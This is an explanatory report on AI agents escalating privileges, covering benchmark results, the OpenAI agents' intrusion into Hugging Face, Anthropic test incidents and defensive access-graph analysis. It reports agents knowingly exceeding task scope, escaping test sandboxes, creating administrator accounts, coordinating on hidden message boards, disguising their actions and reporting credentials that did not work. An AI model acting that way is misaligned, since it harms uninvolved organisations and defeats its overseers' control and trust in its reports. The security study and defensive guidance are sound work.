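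The best evidence that blocked tasks matter comes from the security test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

Being blocked may not have been the only cause. An agent that solves its task can stop, so agents with unsolved tasks probably had more time to explore, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked. It's also uncertain how many tasks were truly impossible. METR reports that the test's creators put the share at roughly 30–40%, well above 22%. Part of the gap could be because OpenAI's scoring checked only the answer, so an agent could "solve" an impossible task by an improper route.

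According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face even though their instructions clearly restricted them to one specified weakness, and their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that running the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

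Agents can also escalate their privileges during ordinary office work. In experiments described in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the AI security company Irregular gave agents routine jobs, such as researching documents and maintaining backups, in a simulated corporate network. Some of them escalated their privileges without being told to. Irregular also describes an earlier case in which an agent on a routine task took login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

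The wording of the instructions may have contributed. Briefly's news summary *Exploit every vulnerability* reports that in one experiment, a senior agent was told to have its two assistants "creatively work around any obstacles". Nobody told the agents to bypass security controls, and a manager might easily give an employee the same advice and expect them to understand its limits.

A company can reduce the pressure on an agent by checking that the agent's account can reach what the task requires, and by accepting "I don't have access to that" as an answer. It should also be suspicious when an agent completes a task it shouldn't have been able to, such as the sales table at the invented company.

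## How well do agents do this in controlled tests?

In a controlled test, privilege escalation is usually the agent's assigned task, whereas the agent that made the sales table escalated because its assigned task was blocked. Researchers build a system with at least one weakness, give an agent limited access, tell it to gain more, and record how far it gets. The earliest tests used single machines, while some recent ones simulate whole corporate networks.

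### One weakness per machine

*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2025) describes one of the first tests, which dates from 2023 and is still in use. It used 12 virtual machines, simulated computers that run inside a real one. Each ran Linux and was secure except for one planted weakness. The agent logged in as an ordinary user and normally had 60 rounds, each usually a single command, to take over *root*, the account with full control of the machine.

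All 12 weaknesses were misconfigurations or poorly protected passwords. On three machines, for example, the ordinary user could read a file that contained root's password, much like the backup password at the invented company. On two others, a scheduled job ran with root's rights but depended on files the ordinary user could change. The researchers left out flaws in the core of the operating system because exploiting them can crash the machine and existing tools cover them well.

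GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, took over 4 of the 12 machines in the basic set-up and 8 in the best one. GPT-3.5-Turbo took over 2, and Llama3-8b, a small model from Meta, took over none. Of two conventional programs for automatic escalation, one took over 2 machines and the other took over 1.

For comparison, a professional tester with seven years' experience solved 9 of the same machines. The tester had about five minutes per machine and could search the internet and use any tool.

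Happe and colleagues describe GPT-4-Turbo's range of 33–83% as comparable to the tester's 75%, but they gave the agent a hint about each machine in the runs that reached 83%, such as that root might be reusing a password, while the tester's 75% was without hints. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4-Turbo's best result was one machine behind the tester's, both without hints (8 against 9) and with them (10 against 11).

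A single tester can't represent a profession, and five minutes per machine is a short time. The tester also solved one machine by recognising a password from an earlier one, which the agents couldn't do because they started each machine afresh. Lin and colleagues' comparison with ten professionals is better evidence of how well people perform.

The human tester and the agents also worked differently, which the totals don't show. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo changed a scheduled job to give the agent root privileges the next time it ran. The agent tried to use those privileges immediately, failed because the job hadn't run yet, and spent its remaining rounds on other ideas without checking again. The human tester also found the scheduled jobs difficult, but did check whether they had run.

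At July 2025 prices, GPT-4-Turbo's best set-up without hints cost $1.54 per solved machine. The researchers estimated the tester's cost at $5.89 based on a typical salary, or $17.67 at a consultancy's rates. The $1.54 covers only model usage, not the work of building the agent.

### Small models on the same machines

A provider such as OpenAI can watch for misuse of the models it hosts, but not of a model that runs on someone's own computer. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, April 2026) tested models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. It reused the 12 machines and sorted them into five classes: programs that run with root's rights, poor password habits, exposed credentials, excessive container permissions and scheduled jobs.

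The table shows how many of the 12 machines each tester took over. The first two rows are from the older study and the rest are from the 2026 one. "Improved" means the researchers added aids to the basic agent.

| Tester | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best set-up | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 5 | 8 |
| Llama3.1 8B (small), basic | 1 | 2 |
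| Llama3.1 8B (small), improved | 2 | 8 |
| Llama3.1 70B (larger), improved | 3 | 10 |

A second small model, Qwen2.5 7B, also reached 8 with the aids and hints. Probst and colleagues emphasise that this matches GPT-4o's score with hints. But GPT-4o didn't have the added aids that the small models had, so the result shows how far such help can raise a weak model's score without establishing that small models have caught up with large ones.

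The improved small models solved only 2 machines without hints, so it matters whether a real intruder would have similar hints. Probst and colleagues argue that the hints resemble what ordinary inspection tools report, but the older study by Happe and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. Hints derived from such a tool's output raised GPT-4-Turbo's score in the basic set-up from 4 to 5, whereas the researchers' own hints raised it to 8. Some of these were very specific, and one named the exact file that a scheduled job ran as root. The hinted scores are therefore closer to what an agent could do with a knowledgeable helper.

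According to Probst and colleagues, the main difficulty was finding the weakness rather than using it. They write that no model searched for passwords in files without hints, although in their own results GPT-4o solved one such machine unaided.

The scoring was also generous, since each model had three runs on each machine and one success was enough to count the machine as solved. A model with a one-in-three chance of success in each independent run would be counted as solving the machine about 70% of the time. With its best-scoring combination of aids, Llama3.1 8B solved eight machines, but at least three of them in only one of the three runs. The researchers therefore claim no statistical significance for the differences between models.

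The study measures usage in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write, rather than in money. Llama3.1 8B wrote nearly four times as many tokens as GPT-4o mini, a cheaper commercial model, and read more than two and a half times as many. When Llama runs on a person's own hardware, the extra tokens take computing time but don't add to provider fees.

### A Windows network

An intruder in a company's network may have to combine information from several machines and accounts. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested whether agents could do this on a practice network with five Windows servers in three domains. The network had many deliberate weaknesses, and programs imitated employees at work.

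This was an *assumed breach* test, which starts inside the network because an intruder will probably get in eventually. The agent controlled a machine on the network and had a list of likely user names, but no passwords. Its goal was to control the whole network, but the researchers measured success by the number of accounts it took over, which is much easier to achieve.

In one experiment, an agent that combined two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, ran six times for about two hours each. It took over at least one account in every run and five different accounts in all, even though 35.9% of its commands were invalid, for example because they contained the wrong parameters.

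In a case very like the backup password, a script in a shared folder contained an employee's credentials, and the agent recognised them every time it examined the script. Happe and Cito note that a conventional scanner wouldn't have used those credentials in later steps. The agent missed a subtler clue, a word in a message between two employees that pointed to a password.

The reported cost of $17.47 per account is the average of the six runs' separate figures. Dividing the total cost by all 11 account takeovers gives $12.63. The runs often took over the same accounts, and dividing by the five different accounts gives $27.79. All three figures are low compared with the $100–300 an hour that the researchers say testing companies charge.

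*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) is a replication report, but not an independent repetition. It covers five model configurations with six runs each, explains how to rebuild the network, and includes the logs and analysis scripts. For o1 paired with GPT-4o, the scripts give an average cost of $23.28 per run, compared with $23.16 in the 2025 paper. This close match makes arithmetic errors less likely, but another team would have to rerun the agents to show that the result holds elsewhere.

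### A 32-step corporate attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and has made its tests harder as the models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. One of the tests used a *cyber range*, an isolated practice network for security testing. This range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking full control of it.

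Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it was the first model to do so. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the Institute's post, gives an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven incomplete attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps.

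The summary also gives an estimate of 20 hours for a person to complete the whole attack. This indicates the size of the task, but it isn't a comparison with people who attempted the range.

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer *checkpoint* (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

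A small improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can make it much more likely to complete a long attack. If all 32 steps are equally difficult and an attempt ends at the first failure, an agent that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will complete the attack in about 30% of attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). Raising its success rate per step to 98.4% doubles this to about 60%. This calculation is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry one.

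These results are five months old, and newer models may do better. The Institute notes that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

### How much ten attempts can show

When three of ten attempts succeed, the true success rate could be well above or below 30%. A *confidence interval* gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with a result. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65%.

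The interval for 6 successes in 10 is about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap considerably. If the two checkpoints were equally able and their nine successes fell by chance among the twenty attempts, the newer one would have at least six of them about 18% of the time. The scores on this range are therefore only weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never done, and that makes an improvement more likely.

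The interval accounts only for chance variation on this one test range. Even a hundred more attempts on the same range wouldn't show how the model would do on a network with different weaknesses. The low end of the interval is still not very reassuring for a defender, because an intruder may be able to try repeatedly.

### Ability, inclination and safeguards

All of these tests measure ability rather than inclination, because the researchers told the agents to break in. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026), AISI reported in September that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked out-of-scope targets without being told to in 29.2% of fully simulated runs.

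Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and point out that final success doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its scope or respected its permissions. Two agents can both take over a practice network, one by the permitted route and the other by attacking the machine that runs the test. Researchers have to examine what each agent did along the way to tell them apart.

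Testing a model without its safeguards can overstate the risk, depending on who can remove them. Probst and colleagues replaced Llama3.1 8B with an altered version without the safety filter, because the original sometimes refused to take part. This doesn't exaggerate the risk much, since a criminal can download such a version too. With a commercial model, normally only the company that hosts it can switch off the safeguards. A test without them shows what the model could do if someone got round them, but probably overstates what an ordinary customer could achieve.

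### Where the tests exaggerate the risk

In all of these tests, the researchers knew a way in existed. Not all real networks have one, so success rates across them would be lower.

Another problem is that a model may remember a published solution instead of working it out, because descriptions of a test that has been public for years may be in its training data. He and colleagues list a 2026 benchmark, CTFusion, which detected 71 cases of memorisation. Success fell by 29% after those cases were removed.

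The researchers in Vienna considered whether their models had learned about the test machines in training, but couldn't rule it out. Happe and Cito searched their logs for agents that used a password before finding it, and found none. This check would expose a model that had memorised a password, but not one that had learned where to look from a public guide. Probst and colleagues acknowledge that the 12 Linux machines were public before any of their models finished training. They argue, reasonably, that the low scores in the basic set-up show that exposure alone isn't enough to do well, but it may still have helped.

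Practice networks can also contain clues that a company's network wouldn't. The users on the Windows network had names from *Game of Thrones*, and the agent noticed and suggested passwords on the same theme. He and colleagues conclude that tests in the style of security competitions tend to overestimate ability in the real world. They add that a pass or fail result can't show whether an agent is skilled or merely suited to the test.

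The most important omission is probably the defenders. The Decoder reports that the AISI range had no security monitoring and nobody to respond to an attack, so an agent didn't need to avoid detection. A company that noticed the intrusion at step 10 could disconnect the machine and prevent the remaining 22 steps. In PACEbench (2025), an earlier benchmark mentioned by He and colleagues, every agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. This result shows how much a single defence can lower a score, but it no longer shows the limits of what agents can do, because models have improved a great deal since then.

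News reports differed on what the lack of defenders in the test means. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* says AISI found that Mythos Preview can't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The Decoder says the test left this open. The Decoder's reading fits the design better, because a range without defences can't show that an agent would fail against them. By May, AISI was building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

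A larger budget can also raise a score. In the older Linux study, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 8 machines instead of 4 when it had twice as many rounds and a much longer memory, but the cost of the whole test rose from $21.81 to $91.44. AISI plots completed steps against tokens used, which is more informative than a single score. Whether a large budget exaggerates the risk depends on the intruder, since the cost may be too high for an opportunist but trivial for a gang that expects a ransom.

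### Where they understate it

Some of the same conditions also make the tests harder than reality. Each Linux machine had only one weakness, so an agent that missed it could not succeed. A real company can have several. If the administrator moves the backup password but leaves the reporting program open, an agent can still read the salaries.

Happe and Cito also restricted their agent. They stopped each run after about two hours, when the agent still had an average of 6.5 promising leads to follow, and they told it not to use a large vulnerability scanner because updating the scanner would have taken hours. An intruder with more time could install the scanner and let the agent finish its leads.

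Most of the models in the Linux and Windows tests are now old. Probst and colleagues expect newer models to score differently, because they do some of the reasoning that the added aids supplied. They also ran every model in the same simple agent to make the comparison fair, but a model can perform differently with software designed for it. Their scores are therefore better for comparing models under equal conditions than for estimating any model's best performance. Nie and colleagues find that assessment methods across the field are often not comparable, so it would be a mistake to treat the Linux, Windows and AISI scores as one measure of progress.

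An attempt that fails the test can still be a serious intrusion. On the AISI range, only attempts that reached step 32 counted as a full takeover, but the seven that fell short in April completed about 18 steps on average. A criminal who wants the fictional company's customer records needs only one account that can read the database, and an agent may reach that account long before the last step.

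## What happened when agents did this in real systems?

One controlled test ended in a real intrusion when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident is unusually well documented because both companies published long accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which includes a detailed timeline, on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report and METR's review appeared on 26 August.

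The agents ran on two OpenAI models. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, did most of the work. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their capabilities.

### A shared credential and a package store

The agents gained their first extra abilities by using access they already had. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but the isolation failed because they all used the same internal package store to get software components. The store ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many of the agents' environments logged in to it with the same credential. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another there. OpenAI says they used only the shared credential and exploited no vulnerability. In July, agents set up a new message board. METR found that the minimal permissions for installing packages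 were enough to do this, because Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

On 26 June, agents in a security test used a previously unknown vulnerability to turn this ordinary access into administrator access. The vulnerability was in an old part of the store's login system, which issued one agent a credential with administrator rights. Another agent used that credential to create a lasting account. Agents could run their own programs inside the store until 4 July. A separate credential for each agent would probably not have prevented this, since an agent could exploit the flaw from an ordinary login.

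OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day, it had also removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the vulnerable functions. Tests resumed on 7 July. These repairs dealt with the known flaw, but from 8 July agents used other, previously unknown flaws in the store to escape the test environment and reach the internet.

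### Ordinary users of Hugging Face

The agents then took over a machine to work from. A customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put a security-testing application online without requiring a login. The agents used the application to gain full control of the container it ran in. The container stayed isolated from the rest of Modal's platform, and Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise the platform itself.

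At Hugging Face, the agents started with ordinary user rights. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the message board for the other agents.

An ordinary user can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, which processes it with programs called *workers*. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to disclose its own settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's *production* systems, the ones that serve real users. A second flaw in the same service let agents run their own programs on the workers, and by the end they had run code on 41 workers. In both cases the service trusted user uploads too much, so an account that should only have been able to supply data gained the rights of the program that processed it.

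### The over-privileged cluster account

The workers ran in containers on a *cluster*, a group of machines (*nodes*) that an organisation manages together. A worker needs to read datasets and little else, but the workers' identities allowed much more, which violated least privilege. One agent used a worker's access to enter a more privileged program, and from there it got past the barrier between container and host and took control of the node underneath.

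Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a worker's service account to read the credential for the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. With that credential, the agent could list about 54 destinations and read a cluster's inventory with what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a secondary account, describes the credential as shared and as amounting to administrator privilege across the environment. Workers did not need to be able to read this credential to process datasets.

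Early on 12 July, agents moved from reading to starting their own programs in two connected clusters. Other agents copied stored production credentials. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

One control worked during this escalation and kept an agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol from reading the cluster's *secrets*, the passwords and keys stored there for programs. The agent ran code on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the node it was running on. Because of the fault that lets a workload use its host's identity, the agent now appeared to the cluster as one of its own machines. It could read information about that node and the container it was in. When it tried to list more of the cluster and read the secrets, the cluster refused because the node's identity, though valid,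 didn't have permission.

The refusal stopped that agent from using that route, but other agents obtained production secrets through other access. The agents needed only one identity with too many rights, and the worker's service account had a right that the node's identity lacked.

The agents used credentials for Hugging Face's private staff network to connect the outside machine to it. Because the credentials were valid, the network's segmentation did not keep the agents from the company's source code, and they downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, which started an automated build, but the change never reached a release.

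### Back inside OpenAI

The agents also escalated their privileges on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents in one test took control of the machine they were running on by exploiting a publicly known flaw in its operating system. In a separate test, agents powered by another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package store that anyone could read. They could use it to create new administrator credentials, which the store accepted.

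From there, these agents gained full administrator rights over an OpenAI cloud cluster and access to the service that stores the company's secrets. They also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but it did set off the alert that began OpenAI's response. The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

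The leftover key shows why changing a stolen password may not be enough. Intruders who have copied the key that a system uses to issue credentials can keep making new ones until the owner replaces the key.

### How much harm the agents did

Hundreds of agents took the about 17,600 recovered actions, most of which failed. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

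Hugging Face says the agents reached customer content in only five datasets, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. In one quoted version of its timeline, the company says those datasets held solutions to the challenges in two security tests, but in the version Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, it says only that their names and files suggest a connection to such challenges.

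OpenAI's list also includes sensitive material other than customer content: the four code repositories, and credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services and staff messaging. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction from public data, reports that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack messages for information about their test.

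Some agents also moved private data through public datasets. One uploaded a private 16-megabyte archive after encrypting it, and another copied in a few private rows. This created a second risk, because outsiders might have found the data without breaking into anything.

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It had also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. The company was still assessing the damage at that point. OpenAI's later report is consistent with these findings, since the one code change it describes never reached a release.

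The harm was limited mainly because the agents were only looking for help with a test. An intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tried to alter software or models that other organisations download, and it isn't clear that Hugging Face would have noticed in time.

### Why the accounts give different dates and numbers

Hugging Face's timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. The timelines differ mainly because Hugging Face used logs it recovered from the outside machine, which begin before the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure, which fits OpenAI's dates.

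This also affects the best-known number, the exact total of 17,613 actions given in Hugging Face's online replay of the attack. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, from noze, breaks that total down by day.

| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

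About 28% of the 17,600 actions came before 11 July, so it is wrong to describe them all as actions inside Hugging Face, as some retellings do. The first disclosure's figure of "more than 17,000" is consistent with that total but less exact.

Other numbers refer to different things. Hugging Face often describes a single agent because it saw one campaign coming from outside, while METR had the agents' messages and could tell hundreds of them apart. The 41 in OpenAI's report refers to workers, and several workers can share a node. OpenAI says the agents took control of "at least one" production node. Intelliway gives 11, which OpenAI's report neither contradicts nor confirms.

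Accounts also differ slightly on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which includes a timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists the contact under 16 July. Either way, OpenAI was asking as a customer whether the break-in had affected its data, and did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

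The strongest evidence that the two companies were describing the same event came on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its records.

METR's review is a useful check on the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't verify OpenAI's whole account. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read this material. In roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it did, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says it left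 out nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the review. METR did not see OpenAI's own report in advance, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

The published counts are best treated as minimums because evidence is still emerging. In September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found signs that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face users' accounts to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used one exposed credential that day to look for a file. Researchers said the probing appeared to go further, but they found no evidence that it led to a breach.

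### Three other cases

In an earlier case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, people had deliberately directed the agents. Anthropic said that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a small number. The agents looked for vulnerabilities, collected credentials and identified the accounts with the highest privileges. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each operation. It also said that Claude sometimes reported having credentials that did not work. Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, and it did not name the victims.

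Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026 is closer to the Hugging Face case. After OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500. This rate doesn't predict how often it would happen if every test had an open connection, because the total counts every run where internet access was possible, whether or not the model tried to use it.

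All six runs took place in an environment operated by Irregular, the company that ran the office-work experiments in which agents also escalated their privileges without being asked. The models were told in their instructions that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

In four runs, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. This is the clearest escalation of the three incidents because the model started with an outsider's access, then reached the company's stored credentials and its data.

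In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public package repository, and 15 real systems ran it. The model considered that the attack might be real but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In the third, an internal research model broke into an application through an exposed debugging page and another flaw. It then recognised that the system belonged to someone unconnected with the test and stopped. Both incidents gave a model unauthorised access, but the published descriptions give less detail about whether it then gained further rights.

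The reported case at a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the least certain. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public traces of OpenAI agents' reported activity against the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They believe the agents' original task was to research public health and other statistics. When the agents struggled to get the data, they used outside services to get round the limits of their environment.

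The investigators found that agents had entered *staging environments*, copies of websites that developers use for testing before a release. Apart from where they are hosted, these are internal applications, but they do not necessarily contain real people's records. Some of the evidence was missing or inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. They did not confirm that an agent entered the Medicare portal or read anyone's medical information.

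| Case | Who set the goal | Main weakness | Access gained | Who reports it | What is unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, for a test that didn't include Hugging Face | Unsafe processing of uploads and excessive rights | Administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, and private code | Both companies | The full number of nodes and all earlier activity |
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Human spies | Software flaws and collected credentials | Privileged accounts at a small number of targets | Anthropic | The victims' names and AI's exact share of the work |
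| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic, for simulated tests | Test machines left connected to the internet, and flaws in the systems they reached | Credentials and database rows in the most serious incident | Anthropic, as described by Mondaq | How far access could have gone in the other two incidents |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Apparently OpenAI, for research tasks | Not established | Staging environments, not confirmed as Medicare's | Majid and colleagues, from public data | Entry to the portal and access to sensitive data |

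In the two cases from AI companies' own security tests, the companies had told the agents to attack something, but not the organisations they attacked. The Australian activity may be more worrying if Majid and colleagues are right about its origin, because looking up health statistics is ordinary office work.

### A new threat or an old failure?

OpenAI calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and describes the incident as the first known unauthorised attack by an "automated agent collective". The claim to be first depends on the word "collective". Human operators directed GTG-1002's agents, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, but neither case involved hundreds of agents organising an attack among themselves. One of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging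 Face attack surprised me*.

Some security engineers see a more ordinary failure. In *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, Akamai divides the attack into seven steps and says that MITRE's catalogue has long included all of them, and that none would have seemed remarkable in a 2015 penetration-testing report. The SANS Internet Storm Center also considers the techniques old and recommends the usual remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials and better monitoring of machine accounts.

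Plenty of evidence supports this view. Six of the seven common faults described earlier appear in the case, including readable credentials and an application with no login. The missing one is a scheduled job that ordinary users can alter. OpenAI gave a shared store to agents that it wanted to keep apart, and it let a test continue after the first alert. Hugging Face's environment had broad access and long-lived credentials, which a hardened environment shouldn't have, although OpenAI's report says that the agents attacked "hardened production environments". OpenAI also concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

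Akamai's argument is weaker for the package store. A catalogue of techniques lists general methods, so even a new vulnerability usually fits an existing category. Finding unpatched flaws takes more skill than using a password left in a file. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack very sophisticated and reports that JFrog's release notes credit eight flaws to OpenAI. The agents may have used fewer than eight, because OpenAI also had its own models search for vulnerabilities after the incident.

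The best evidence for a shift is how the agents worked together. No person directed the individual steps, yet METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk, because the results would help the others. A conventional attack program doesn't do this, and a human team of several hundred would be expensive and hard to coordinate.

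Hugging Face concluded that agents let attackers test far more paths and replace failed ones much faster, which makes ordinary weaknesses riskier to leave in place. This fits the evidence better than either slogan. It doesn't show that ordinary defences have stopped working, since an ordinary defence denied access to the cluster's secrets.

We can't tell from this case how a well-protected company would have fared, because too many of the usual protections were missing or incomplete. It is also unclear how soon criminals could do the same. OpenAI predicts that they will use groups of agents in more sophisticated attacks, and calls this a credible near-term threat. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards and a lot of computing power. A criminal would need a model that would carry out the attack and the money to run hundreds of copies. At least one group, GTG-1002, had such a model in 2025,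 though it operated on a smaller scale and with people in charge.

Both sides have something to gain from their description. Akamai sells security products, and a company whose agents broke into another may prefer to talk about a change in the whole industry's threats than about how it isolated them. Schneier is more direct about responsibility and asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control across the early internet. Its author, a graduate student, was convicted under the same law.

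## How can an organisation find and rank its own escalation paths first?

The broad access and long-lived credentials at Hugging Face existed before the agents arrived, so the company could in principle have found them first. To do this, an organisation has to know what it owns, work out which weaknesses an attacker could combine, and decide which to close, because it will rarely have time to close them all.

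### The inventory

An organisation starts with an inventory of its accounts, services, owners, credentials and access. This includes accounts used by programs and AI agents as well as people, and internal applications that nobody has opened for years. Each account and service needs a named owner who can say whether it is still in use. The inventory should record where each credential is stored and what it gives access to, but not the password itself. It should also show who can reach what, including through group membership.

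At the invented company, the entry for the backup program would show that the administrator owns the program, that its password is stored in the shared folder, and that every staff account can read that folder. Anyone who reads the entry can see the problem without attacking anything.

The information needed to find escalation paths usually has to come from several systems. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It combined login records, scans that showed which accounts had administrator rights on each machine, and network records that helped match the two. The systems that collected this data had taken several person-years to build. A small company needs much less, but it too will have to combine information from more than one system.

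A finished inventory is as useful to an intruder as to the defender, so the organisation has to protect it as carefully as its most powerful credentials. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because the data was so sensitive.

### Access as a graph

The organisation can then turn the inventory into an *access graph*, in which arrows connect accounts, machines and applications. An arrow from one item to another means that control of the first gives control of the second. An item is *reachable* from another if a chain of arrows leads to it.

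Suppose the invented company's graph has seven arrows and six items: a staff account (S), the wiki (W), the file store (F), the build server (B), the backup account (K) and the administrator's account (A).

| Arrow | Why control passes along it | What closing it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| S→W | Any staff account can install add-ons in the wiki | Teams would have to ask for add-ons |
| S→F | Staff can read and edit the shared files | Staff would lose their shared files |
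| W→B | The wiki stores a build-server password so that it can show results | The wiki would stop showing results |
| F→B | The build server runs a script from the file store, which staff can edit | Programmers would have to keep the script elsewhere |
| B→K | The backup account logs in to the build server each night, which exposes its credential there | The build server would need a separate backup account |
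| K→A | The backup account can read a saved copy of the login system, including the administrator's credentials | Someone else would have to back up the login system |
| F→A | An old script in the file store contains the administrator's password | The administrator would have to change the password |

Three paths lead from the staff account to the administrator's account:

- S→W→B→K→A
- S→F→B→K→A
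- S→F→A

Removing B→K closes the two longer paths but leaves S→F→A open. The company can't remove S→F without taking the file store away from its staff, so F→A must go too. Removing both arrows leaves no path from S to A.

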